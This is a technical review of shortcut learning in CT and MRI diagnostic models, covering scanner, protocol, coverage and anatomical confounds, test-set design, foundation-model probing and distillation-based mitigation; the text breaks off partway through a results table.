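# Shortcut learning from anatomical and scanner confounds in CT and MRI volumes, and how fixes are validated

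## Shortcut learning and three-dimensional scans: the basic ideas

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches correct answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them in the training data. The model then fails on data where the cue and the answer no longer occur together. In medical imaging, the answer is usually a diagnosis, and the cue can be almost anything that differs between the scans of sick and healthy people, such as the make of the scanner or the width of the skull. Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce three-dimensional scans, or volumes, which record a great deal of this incidental information along with the signs of disease.

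The concern came to medicine from general machine learning, where *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "shortcut learning" to a varied set of failures. One example was a pneumonia detector for chest radiographs (ordinary flat X-ray images). It had learned to tell hospitals apart, in part from a metal token on the scan, and scored well by using each hospital's pneumonia rate. The best-known medical examples come from chest radiographs. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes chest drains that serve as a cue for collapsed lung, and *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reported that COVID-19 classifiers relied on regions outside the lungs.

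### How CT and MRI make a volume

CT records depth, which a radiograph loses by flattening the body onto one plane. An X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section, or slice, from those measurements. One slice takes about 700,000 measurements (1,000 angles times 700 detector channels), according to the University of Michigan's *X-Ray Computed Tomography*. Each slice usually represents 1 to 10 millimetres of tissue, and the computer stacks the slices into a volume (*Computed Tomography*, a 2022 explainer from NIBIB, a US government research institute).

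MRI uses a magnet and radio pulses instead of X-rays. The magnet lines up protons, mostly those in the body's water. A radio pulse tips them out of line, and they give off a signal as they settle back. NIST's *How Does an MRI Machine Work?* explains that magnetic fields that vary across the body encode where each signal came from, making a three-dimensional image possible. Ordinary MRI brightness has no fixed scale, unlike CT brightness, where water is 0 and air about −1,000. The same tissue can therefore look lighter on one MRI machine than on another, and that difference alone may be enough for a network to identify the machine.

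A voxel is the smallest element of a volume, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. Voxels need not be cubes. In the shoulder MRI scans used in *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model*, the most common pixel size within a slice was about 0.31 mm, but the slice spacing, the distance from one slice to the next, ranged from 3 to 5 mm. Slice thickness is a separate setting and ranged from 2 to 4.5 mm in the same scans. When the spacing exceeds the thickness, the scan does not record the tissue between slices. Thick slices cause what Abramson, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Imaging Guidelines for 3-D Modeling of Pediatric Solid Tumors*, call volume averaging, in which a structure that fills only part of a slice blends with its surroundings. Researchers commonly resample all scans to one voxel size, as the shoulder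 study did, to give the network a uniform grid. But interpolation cannot restore detail that a coarse scan never recorded, so scans with different original spacings can still differ in blur.

The field of view is the block of the body that a volume covers. One chest CT may stop at the base of the lungs while another includes part of the abdomen. In registration, software shifts and rotates a scan to align it with a template, a standard reference anatomy, so that a given coordinate marks roughly the same place in every patient. Many pipelines also rescale the scan to the template's overall size, and some warp it locally. Each version removes different information. For example, rescaling removes most of the differences in brain size between patients, which shifting and rotating preserve. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*,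 found that Alzheimer's models have used both registered and nearly unprocessed brain scans as inputs, and they treat a model's performance as dependent on such choices.

### Whole volumes, patches and slices

A network can process a whole volume at once by applying small three-dimensional filters across it. This keeps the full anatomy in view but takes a lot of memory, so researchers often shrink the scan first. Cutting the volume into patches takes less memory. In *Automated Segmentation of Lymph Nodes on Neck CT Scans Using Deep Learning*, the network trained on blocks of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, and at test time a window of that size slid across the whole scan. Treating each slice as a two-dimensional image takes the least memory. The slice-based networks in *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* scored 32 slices of a breast MRI separately and used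 the highest score as the prediction for the volume. Other methods fall between these, such as feeding in a slice together with its neighbours.

More context does not guarantee better results. On a small set of brain scans, *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* reports an AUC of 0.525 for a whole-volume network and 0.745 for a slice-based one that had first trained on other images. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

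The choice also affects which shortcuts a network can learn. A whole-volume network can use head size, position and coverage. At one millimetre per voxel, a patch 96 voxels wide spans less than ten centimetres, too little to show the width of an adult head, but it still contains the scanner's noise texture. When a network reads one slice at a time, the amount of the body a scan covers can still affect the result through the rule that combines the slices. If scans differ in length and the rule takes the highest slice score, a longer scan has more chances of a high score.

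### Confounders and shortcuts

Suppose one hospital runs a memory clinic and owns one make of scanner, while another hospital scans mostly healthy volunteers on a different make. A causal graph of the situation, in which each arrow means "influences", has two routes from hospital to image:

hospital → disease → image

hospital → scanner → image

A network is meant to diagnose a disease from its effects in the image, such as shrunken brain tissue. But it can also infer the scanner from the noise texture, the hospital from the scanner, and the likely diagnosis from the hospital. The scanner is then a confounder, a variable that is associated with the diagnosis in the data and also leaves a trace in the image. A shortcut is a cue, such as that trace, that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it where doctors will use the model.

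Researchers use the word "confounder" in different ways. In causal statistics, it means a common cause of two things, which in this graph is the hospital. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) defines the word in roughly that way but gives scanner type as its imaging example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the strict sense. A looser sense that includes the scanner is common in imaging research, and it suits the problem because a network can exploit the scanner whether or not the scanner causes anything.

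The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from how the data were collected. Scanners don't cause dementia, so a correlation between the two comes from data collection. Correlations between sex and disease are harder to classify, because men may really have a given disease more often than women. In an example from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), a dataset with more male than female cases leads an ordinary classifier to rely on sex when it reads chest X-rays. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the distinction exact by splitting the image into features that the disease causes, x_Z, and features that an attribute such as sex causes, x_A. They call a distribution unbiased when the attribute features add nothing to a prediction from the disease features,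 so that p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A), where y is the label.

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) divides confounders into those that belong to the patient (demographic and anatomical) and those that belong to the environment (objects or tags in the picture, and properties of the imaging itself, such as noise). A structural confound is a confounder that appears in the shape, size, position or coverage of what a volume shows. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes two anatomical types, local deformations and differences in overall form, and contrasts both with intensity artefacts. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) reports particularly strong effects of sex and head size in brain MRI, even after a standard statistical correction for them.

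Confounds such as age and sex are also harder to remove cleanly than a tag. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, note that a visible mark can be read exactly from the image, whereas age and sex can only be partly inferred from a brain scan, and that age-related brain changes may themselves affect disease risk. Erasing every trace of age might therefore remove medical information, which erasing a tag does not.

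### Why ordinary training rewards any predictive cue

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network to minimise its average error on the training scans. The usual error measure is cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for each scan, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If half the scans are diseased and the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to disease in every scan, its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a cue appears in 70% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones. A network that assigns disease a probability of 0.7 when the cue is present and 0.3 when it is absent has an average error of 0.61. If the cue appears in 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average error falls to 0.33. Cross-entropy depends only on the predictions and labels, not on why the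 cue is associated with disease.

Using the cue still improves predictions when the network also detects real signs of disease. If the cue is independent of those signs within each class, its presence multiplies the odds of disease by 0.7/0.3, about 2.3, or by 9 in the stronger case. When the anatomy alone implies a 50% probability of disease, the cue raises it to 70%, or to 90% in the stronger case. The best possible predictor for such data therefore uses the cue, which is why Jones and Glocker locate the problem in the dataset, since even a "perfect" model would reflect it.

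Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a version of this. They assume that an outcome is the sum of an image effect f_X(X), a covariate effect f_Z(Z), a constant and noise. A network that receives only the image then converges on f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X], which is the true image effect plus the part of the covariate's effect that can be predicted from the image. More data does not shrink this extra term. They tested this on brain MRI from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, by resampling scans so that age either was or was not correlated with heavy drinking. On a test set with no link between age and drinking, a 3D network had an AUC of about 0.70 after training on data without the link and about 0.62 after training on data with it.

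Networks may also favour a shortcut over equally good evidence. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that noisy disease features push models towards cleaner, spurious features. CT and MRI volumes seem prone to this problem, since an early tumour may fill only a few hundred of a scan's millions of voxels, while scanner noise affects all of them.

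### One cue, three test sets

A test set might contain 100 diseased and 100 healthy scans, with the cue in 70 of the diseased scans and 30 of the healthy ones. A classifier that calls a scan diseased exactly when the cue is present gets 70 scans right in each class, an accuracy of 70%. This test set is matched, meaning it keeps the training correlation. A balanced test set removes the correlation by putting the cue in half of each class, and an inverted test set reverses it.

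| Test set | Cue in diseased / healthy scans | Accuracy | Cue in diseased / healthy scans, stronger link | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 70% / 30% | 70% | 90% / 10% | 90% |
| Balanced | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% |
| Inverted | 30% / 70% | 30% | 10% / 90% | 10% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and only the mixture of patients changes. Two other measures do not depend on that mixture. One is the subgroup gap, the difference between patients with and without the confounder in true positive rate (the share of diseased scans that the model catches) or in false positive rate (the share of healthy scans that it wrongly flags). Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, use the gap in true positive rate as a standard test of fairness. Here the classifier catches every diseased patient who has the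 confounder and none who lacks it, so this gap is 100 points in all six cells of the table.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group when the scans are divided by both label and confounder, which gives four groups here. It is zero for the cue-only classifier. Real models are less extreme, but their average accuracy can still be much higher than their worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 90.7% average accuracy after ordinary training and 64.9% in the worst group. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that minority groups contribute little to an average loss.

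Both measures need careful interpretation. With 200 scans and a 90/10 link, the two rare groups contain ten scans each, so one scan changes a group's accuracy by ten points. A gap between subgroups also doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. If patients at one hospital arrive with more advanced tumours, a model that relies only on the tumour will detect more tumours there.

### Why a random hold-out set cannot reveal a shortcut

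Researchers usually set aside a random share of their scans for testing. This produces a matched test set, in which the scans come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training scans, in the same proportions. This is true even when researchers keep all slices from one patient on the same side of the split, as Chen and colleagues require.

Suppose a hypothetical model A uses both disease signs and the cue, and is right on 90% of scans where the cue points to the correct label and 60% where it points to the wrong one. Model B ignores the cue and is right on 78% of both. Under the 70/30 link, A scores 81% on the matched set (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60), 75% on the balanced set and 69% on the inverted one, while B scores 78% on all three. Anyone choosing by the hold-out score would pick A. If A's accuracy on each type of scan stayed the same under a 90/10 link, its matched score would rise to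 87% and its inverted score would fall to 63%. The drop from matched to inverted would double from 12 points to 24, although A's reliance on the cue had not changed. A small drop under a weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't rely on the cue.

Juodelyte and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments when they added a tag to a growing share of diseased chest radiographs. As the share grew, the AUC rose on test images tagged the same way and fell on a reversed test set, where the tag appeared on healthy images instead. In the reversed test on CT slices, the AUC of a network pretrained on everyday photographs fell from 0.84 to 0.02.

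Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to find fluid around the lungs on radiographs in which sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. Its AUC was 0.79 on the dataset's own test set, which they had not re-sorted to copy that link, 0.79 on a balanced set, and 0.46 on one with the link inverted. Showing the network the rare combinations more often during training raised these scores to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84, so the shortcut had lowered the AUC by about 0.09 even on the two test sets where no drop was visible.

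Mitigations, meaning any changes to data, training or model that aim to reduce reliance on a shortcut, are similarly hard to evaluate. Jones and Glocker prove that, for an ideal model on test data distributed like the training data, discarding a cue that carries extra information about the label must lose some of the information needed for prediction. A mitigation that works can therefore appear to make the model worse when tested on a random hold-out set.

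## Confounds found in real CT and MRI scans

A confounder becomes a shortcut only when three separate conditions hold. The variable must be readable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the images alone. It must be correlated with the diagnosis in the dataset, which researchers can check from patient records without any model. The diagnostic model must also use it, meaning that the model's output depends on the variable's effect on the scan. Much of the published work on CT and MRI establishes only that the variable is readable.

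It is hardest to show that a model uses a confounder. The most direct test is a counterfactual pair, two versions of one scan that differ only in the confounder. If a model has learned to associate scans from one machine with disease, editing a healthy person's scan to look as if it came from that machine should raise the disease score. But the score may also change because the training data contained no images like the edited one. This problem, known as distribution shift, can cause errors that don't follow any correlation in the training data.

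### Scanner and protocol

Manufacturers use different detectors and image-forming software, which affect the noise and texture of a scan. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, isolated this effect by scanning one phantom, a paper model of human anatomy printed in iodine ink, on 13 CT scanners from four manufacturers. Since the phantom never changed, any differences came from the machines and their settings. Image features grouped visibly by manufacturer, including features from a network pretrained on a large set of CT scans, so the manufacturer appears to be identifiable from the images. A classifier still told four kinds of liver tissue apart almost perfectly, even on scanners absent from its training data. However, the task was easy, and every scanner had imaged the same tissues, so there was no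 correlation between manufacturer and label for a network to exploit.

One source of such differences in CT is the reconstruction kernel, a filter that software applies when computing slices from the X-ray measurements. A soft kernel reduces noise but blurs fine detail, while a sharp one preserves edges but leaves more noise. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) compared soft and sharp reconstructions of the same lung-screening scans, so each pair differed only in the kernel. Switching the kernel changed a nodule detector's diameter measurements by 0.27 mm on average and moved 8 of 155 nodules across a size threshold that guides follow-up. Detection confidence did not change significantly. The measurement errors ran in both directions, and nothing in the results suggests that the detector treated a sharp kernel as a sign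 of disease.

Four simple measures of noise and sharpness also identified the reconstruction kernel, with an AUC of about 0.95. A classifier trained on the detector's internal features from three manufacturers' scans separated soft from sharp kernels on a fourth manufacturer's scans, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. File headers were less informative. In a phantom dataset, the header gave the same kernel name, "STANDARD", for two different reconstruction methods, so researchers who balance their data by header fields may leave this confounder in place.

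Reconstruction kernels can correlate with diagnoses because radiology departments choose them to suit the type of exam. *RIQE* (2026) describes a public CT collection in which every Siemens chest scan had a sharp kernel and 1.5 mm slices, and every Siemens abdominal scan had a softer kernel and 5 mm slices. If the lung cancers in a dataset came from dedicated chest scans and the healthy lungs came from the top of abdominal scans, kernel and slice thickness would both predict cancer.

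In MRI, the strength of the magnet can be a confound, like the make of scanner. Most hospital magnets work at 1.5 or 3 tesla. A stronger field gives more signal relative to noise, alters the contrast between tissues and increases distortion near air and metal. If patients and healthy volunteers came from hospitals with magnets of different strengths, field strength would predict the diagnosis.

Researchers cannot balance a dataset across every acquisition setting. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) counted 21,660 distinct configurations among 169,634 brain MRI volumes from two London hospital trusts, an average of fewer than eight volumes each. The mix of hospitals can also differ between the training and test sets of one study. *Pixels to Prognosis* (Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2025) analysed CT scans from 876 lung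 cancer patients, and one French hospital supplied 14% of the training set and 30% of the test set.

Contrast phase is the stage an injected iodine dye has reached in the body when a CT scan is taken. Iodine absorbs X-rays strongly, so the dye brightens the arteries first, then the portal vein and the liver, before it drains away. The brightness of the aorta alone may reveal the phase. Phase can correlate with diagnosis because doctors choose it based on the disease they suspect. For example, a scan for liver cancer usually includes an arterial phase, while a scan for kidney stones usually needs no dye.

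Unlike the reconstruction kernel, the contrast phase can also determine how much of the disease is visible. *TriALS* (2026) shows a patient with one liver lesion visible without dye, two in the arterial phase, one in the venous phase and two in the delayed phase. These differences in visibility make a model's poor performance hard to interpret. In *BenchX* (2026), a comparison of cancer detectors, one model found 85.7% of cancers on venous scans but 5.6% on scans without dye. The model may have learned to treat missing dye as a sign of health, but the tumours may also have been too faint, or the training data may have included too few scans without dye.

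Merlin is a CT foundation model, a large network pretrained on many scans so that others can reuse it for new tasks. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) reports that Merlin was trained on 15,331 abdominal scans from one medical centre, 97% of them in the portal venous phase. Merlin therefore had little opportunity to learn a link between contrast phase and disease, but its behaviour on other phases is largely extrapolation.

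### Slice thickness, coverage and position

Thick slices blur small structures, lower noise, and affect any calculation that compares neighbouring voxels. In a scan with 0.7 mm pixels and 5 mm slices, the neighbour in the next slice is about seven times as far away as the neighbour in the same slice. Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation*, measured how this affects texture in 685 lung nodules on CT and 209 breast MRI scans. Some measurements changed when they overwrote the recorded voxel size without changing the image. Resampling to 1 mm cubes, the usual remedy, caused larger changes because interpolation alters the image.

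Slice thickness would become correlated with disease if doctors ordered a thin-slice follow-up only after a suspicious first scan. It is less clear whether a diagnostic model would use this correlation. *REFORM-3D* (2026) changed the voxel spacing of the same CT and MRI scans and found that the features of 3D foundation models shifted. Because the paired scans differed only in spacing, the test shows that spacing affects the features, but it does not show that any model used spacing to make a diagnosis.

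Coverage depends on where the operator starts and stops the scan. A scan to check how far a cancer has spread often runs from the chest to the pelvis, while a scan for one symptom may cover a single region. Preprocessing can make this difference more obvious. Merlin's software resamples each scan to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 mm, then pads or crops it to 224 × 224 × 160 voxels, a block about 34 cm wide and 48 cm long. Padding adds blank slices to the ends of a scan shorter than 48 cm, and the number of blank slices gives the scan's original length.

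Direct evidence that CT models exploit coverage is scarce. *Virtual-Eyes* (2025) applied lung-focused preprocessing to screening scans and compared Merlin's cancer scores before and after. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of scores was 0.708, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. But the scores barely predicted cancer, with an AUC of 0.507 before preprocessing and 0.567 after. The result therefore shows little more than that Merlin's output was sensitive to what the preprocessing changed.

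A patient's position and movement can also be confounds. Patients too ill to raise their arms keep them at their sides during a CT of the trunk, and the arm bones cause streaks across the image. MRI takes minutes rather than seconds, so movement during the scan blurs the image and leaves faint repeated copies of the anatomy. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) links this artefact to Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, and to dementia, which may make it hard to follow instructions to lie still. Because the disease itself produces the correlation, it might persist at another hospital, but it would weaken wherever staff used faster scans or sedated their patients.

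### The patient's anatomy

Sex, age and body size affect a volume directly. Men have larger heads on average, and brain tissue shrinks with age while the fluid-filled ventricles widen. A large body absorbs more X-rays, which makes a CT scan noisier unless the scanner raises the dose. Body size can also affect the volume through the reconstruction settings. In the collection that *RIQE* describes, the reconstructed region was 282 to 500 mm across, so pixel width varied from 0.55 to 0.98 mm. If operators fit the region to the patient, pixel width becomes a rough measure of girth.

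Data collection can exaggerate a real correlation. Dementia is more common in old age, but comparing clinic patients with student volunteers makes the link far stronger in the data than in the population. Skull outline and tumour size are harder to classify as confounds because both may carry medical information.

A network can detect an attribute in a medical image even when nobody knows how the image reveals it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) describes work by Judy Gichoya and colleagues in which networks recognised patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans. The confounders the researchers measured did not explain the result, and the networks still succeeded when the images were heavily degraded.

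### Treatment

Implants and tubes leave some of the most visible traces in scans. Metal blocks so many X-rays that bright and dark streaks appear across the surrounding tissue in a CT image. In MRI, metal disturbs the magnetic field, which leaves a dark gap in the image and distorts the anatomy around it. These objects can predict a diagnosis because they reflect a patient's medical history. A coil in a brain artery usually means an earlier aneurysm, and a shunt usually means a build-up of fluid. A model that relied on such objects would perform worse on new patients than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

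Most evidence that models use confounds comes from 2D images. Chest drains are the familiar example. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, 2024) also found that heatmaps for a model detecting enlarged hearts on chest radiographs highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. *MedQA-MM* (2026) covered a broader range of medical images. It checked 1,347 image questions in which a device or implant might give away the answer, and confirmed 9 shortcuts, with 48 borderline cases. This audit measured how often a device could help a model, but didn't test whether any model used one. The CT evidence on devices, coverage and contrast phase is thinner than the MRI evidence on scanning site, and even the MRI evidence is mostly about whether the site can be identified from the scan.

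### Manufacturer and task difficulty in head CT

*Name that manufacturer* (Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues, 2020), an early CT experiment on scanner manufacturer, used 782 head scans from two Boston hospitals. Half came from General Electric (GE) scanners and half from Siemens scanners, and patients in the two halves were similar in age and sex. A small network given three slices per scan identified the manufacturer with about 98% accuracy and never misclassified a Siemens scan as GE. The experiment also tested whether manufacturer differences affect harder tasks more.

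They then placed an artificial sphere in half of each manufacturer's scans to represent a tumour or bleed. In the easy task, every sphere had a radius of 21 to 26 mm. In the medium task, 20% of the spheres were smaller and fainter, and in the hard task 35% were. The table gives results for networks trained only on GE scans.

| Task | Accuracy on GE | Accuracy on Siemens | False positive rate on GE | False positive rate on Siemens |
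|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.6% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 92.5% | 70.0% | 7.9% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 88.1% | 67.9% | 16.7% | 54.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 15 points on the easy task, 22 on the medium and 20 on the hard. Most of the loss came from networks detecting spheres in Siemens scans that had none. Biondetti and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer's effect is related to task difficulty. The results support this only loosely, because the loss did not grow from the medium task to the hard one, and networks trained on Siemens scans showed a different pattern. They did equally well on both makes in the easy task, six points better on GE in the medium task and seven points worse on GE in the hard one. The results are also uncertain because many training runs failed on the harder tasks, and the averages cover the best six models for each condition, from about 300 in all.

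The experiment shows that the manufacturer can be identified from a scan and that a change of manufacturer can reduce performance. It does not show a shortcut, because manufacturer was not correlated with the label. Spheres were equally common in scans from both manufacturers. The networks in the table were also trained on scans from a single manufacturer, so their false alarms on Siemens scans are a clear case of distribution shift.

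### Scanning site in brain MRI

In datasets from many hospitals, sites can differ in scanner, protocol and patient selection. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, assembled 1,880 brain MRI scans from 41 sites, originally collected to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy participants. They instead trained a 3D network to predict the site, using 80% of each site's scans for training and the rest for testing.

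The researchers tested whether a network could identify the site each brain scan came from, using three versions of the data. The first was ordinary scans with the skull removed and the brain aligned to a template. In the second, software also adjusted the spread of brightness in each scan to match a reference. The third discarded brightness and kept only a map of how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit the template. The network identified the site correctly for 85% of ordinary scans, 85% of brightness-matched scans and 54% of shape maps. When the researchers randomly assigned the scans to ten artificial sites, accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance.

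Matching brightness therefore removed almost none of the site information. The shape result is harder to interpret because different sites recruit different people, whose brains differ in shape, but scanner distortions and registration errors would also appear in the maps. Since the 41 sites varied in size, 54% should again be compared with the score from always guessing the largest site, which would be higher than one in 41.

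The network learned to predict only the site. Souza and colleagues then tested whether sex, age, disease status and scanner type each helped explain its accuracy. Disease status and scanner type contributed significantly for all three kinds of data, and age did so only for the shape maps. On ordinary scans, the network identified the correct site for 93% of healthy participants but only 75% of patients. On shape maps, the figures were 74% and 32%.

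This is strong evidence that site can be identified from the scans, and some evidence that site and disease status were linked in the data. The studies in the collection recruited differently. One aimed to cover the whole course of Parkinson's disease, while another mainly enrolled newly diagnosed patients. Souza and colleagues infer that a Parkinson's model trained on these scans "could end up being a secret site classifier". They acknowledge that they did not show this, and they trained no Parkinson's model to test it.

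### What foundation models encode

A confound in a foundation model's features could affect many later diagnostic tools, because they may all share those features. Researchers usually test these models with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal features to see what information they contain. Probes for scanner and site are more common in MRI than in CT. Mali and colleagues warn that foundation models may inherit scanner-specific biases, but did not test the one they used on lung CT. Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, trained VoxelFM on more than 137,000 CT studies and tested how well it retrieved scans with matching abnormalities. The right scan was among the top 10 of 100 candidates 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They suggest that the features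 may reflect manufacturer, protocol and scan coverage more than disease, but did not measure this. Amirian and colleagues provide more direct evidence from phantom scans, in which features from a CT-pretrained network grouped by manufacturer.

Rahbar probed two versions of that same type of network, one pretrained on CT and the other on brain scans, using brain MRI from 546 people at six sites in an autism study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for site scored 0.93 on the CT-pretrained network and 0.95 on the brain-pretrained one, while no probe for sex, age or autism scored above 0.41. However, probes for site also scored 0.96 on an untrained copy with random weights and 0.95 on the scans themselves, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. Pretraining had therefore not created the site signal, and a high probe score without these two controls is weak evidence of what a model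 learned. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis barely lowered the site scores, so these differences between the people scanned did not explain them.

Some researchers go further and infer that models use the confounds their features encode. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) examined models of functional MRI, which records brain activity over time, on scans from a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The features clustered by site. One site separated its scans into batches, although it had used the same scanner and settings throughout. The paper suggests that diagnostic accuracy on such features comes partly from site differences. This is plausible where site and diagnosis are correlated, but clustering alone cannot establish it.

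*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) gives the best reason for caution, because the features that best identified the source dataset also worked best on new datasets. Luu and Tuchinov pooled 17 public brain MRI datasets, most of which cover a single disease, so knowing the dataset largely reveals the diagnosis. Probes trained on eight sets of features identified the source dataset with an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, where chance is 0.06. Luu and Tuchinov then trained probes to recognise the type of MRI sequence, such as T1 or T2, on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. Features from the 3DINO model had the highest accuracy on both tasks, at 0.95 for the source dataset and 0.72 for the sequence type on new datasets. They should have done worst on the second task if encoding the dataset caused failures on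 new data. A copy of the 3DINO network with random weights scored 0.79 and 0.50.

Luu and Tuchinov trace the failures to how the features represented the sequences. For example, the difference between T1 and T2 pointed in a different direction in each dataset's features, so a rule learned on some datasets did not fit the next. Four methods of removing the dataset signal brought no significant improvement. Sequence type is much easier to recognise than most diseases, and a diagnostic model could still exploit the dataset signal, but these results show that a high probe score does not prove that it does.

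Removing a variable that can be read from a network's features can also make the network worse at its task. Rahbar erased the site signal from every stage of the brain-pretrained network and tested how well it outlined brain structures at new sites. Overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Erasing the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83, so the features that carried information about the site also carried information about anatomy.

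## The case for testing on artificial marks in flat images, and its limits

A planted artefact is a mark or noise pattern that researchers add to images so that it predicts the diagnosis. With real scans, a probe can detect a confounder in a network's features, but this does not show that the network uses it. Researchers who plant the cue know which images contain it and how closely it follows the label. They also keep the originals, so every marked image has an exact counterfactual, the same image without the mark. They can train the same network on the originals to measure how much the shortcut reduced performance.

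Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, 2025) added artificial cues to chest radiographs, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and to close-up photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to detect malignancy. The cue was faint random noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. It matched the diagnosis in 75% to 100% of training images and was equally common in both classes at test time. With noise on the radiographs, ordinary training produced a gap in true positive rate of 0.45 at 75%, 0.75 at 85%, 0.94 at 95% and 1.00, the largest possible, at 100%. Only the strength of the link between cue and diagnosis changed between these runs, so the stronger link caused the larger gap.

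The clean originals matter just as much, because they can be used to train a control network that has no shortcut to learn, which is impossible in a real dataset with a real confounder. This network still showed a gap of 0.13 on noisy radiographs and 0.41 on noisy skin photographs, probably because the noise hides useful texture. Ordinary training with a 75% link gave a smaller gap on the skin photographs, 0.25, which could be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut without the control.

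A planted cue can also show at which layers of a network a shortcut appears. Boland and colleagues attached probes to successive layers and found that noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, while squares did so only in later ones. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) had already linked a cue's visual complexity to the depth at which it appears and to how heavily a model relies on it. In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues planted artefacts with chosen spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns). Networks overfitted to an artefact when its frequencies matched those they tended to learn first. Reconstruction kernels in CT also alter a scan's frequencies, so these artefacts are closer to a real CT confounder than squares are.

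### Distillation from specialist teachers

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to copy the predictions of another (the teacher). Boland and colleagues use it to keep the student away from a shortcut. They set aside 20% of the training images, free of the cue and balanced between the classes, and train a teacher on them. They then freeze the teacher and fit a probe to each of its intermediate layers, which estimates the probability of disease from that layer's features. The student trains on the other 80% of the images, which contain the shortcut. After each pass through the data, the researchers hold the student fixed and refit its own probes. The student minimises

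L = L_CE + Σᵢ D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy, pᵢ is the student's prediction at layer i and qᵢ is the teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they separate. The sum also includes the final output.

Suppose the teacher gives a diseased image a probability of 0.6, while the cue would let the student reach 0.95. That move lowers the student's cross-entropy by 0.46 but adds a penalty of 0.33 at each layer where its prediction moves that far from the teacher's. The shortcut therefore still lowers the total loss when the penalty applies only at the final output, but raises it when the same penalty applies at two layers. The experiments fit this arithmetic. When noise on radiographs was perfectly linked to the label, distilling only the final output left a gap of 0.83, and adding five intermediate layers reduced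 it to 0.38.

The table gives the gap in true positive rate for each cue.

| Images and cue | Clean training | Ordinary, 75% link | Distilled, 75% link | Ordinary, 100% link | Distilled, 100% link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, noise | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Chest, fixed square | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
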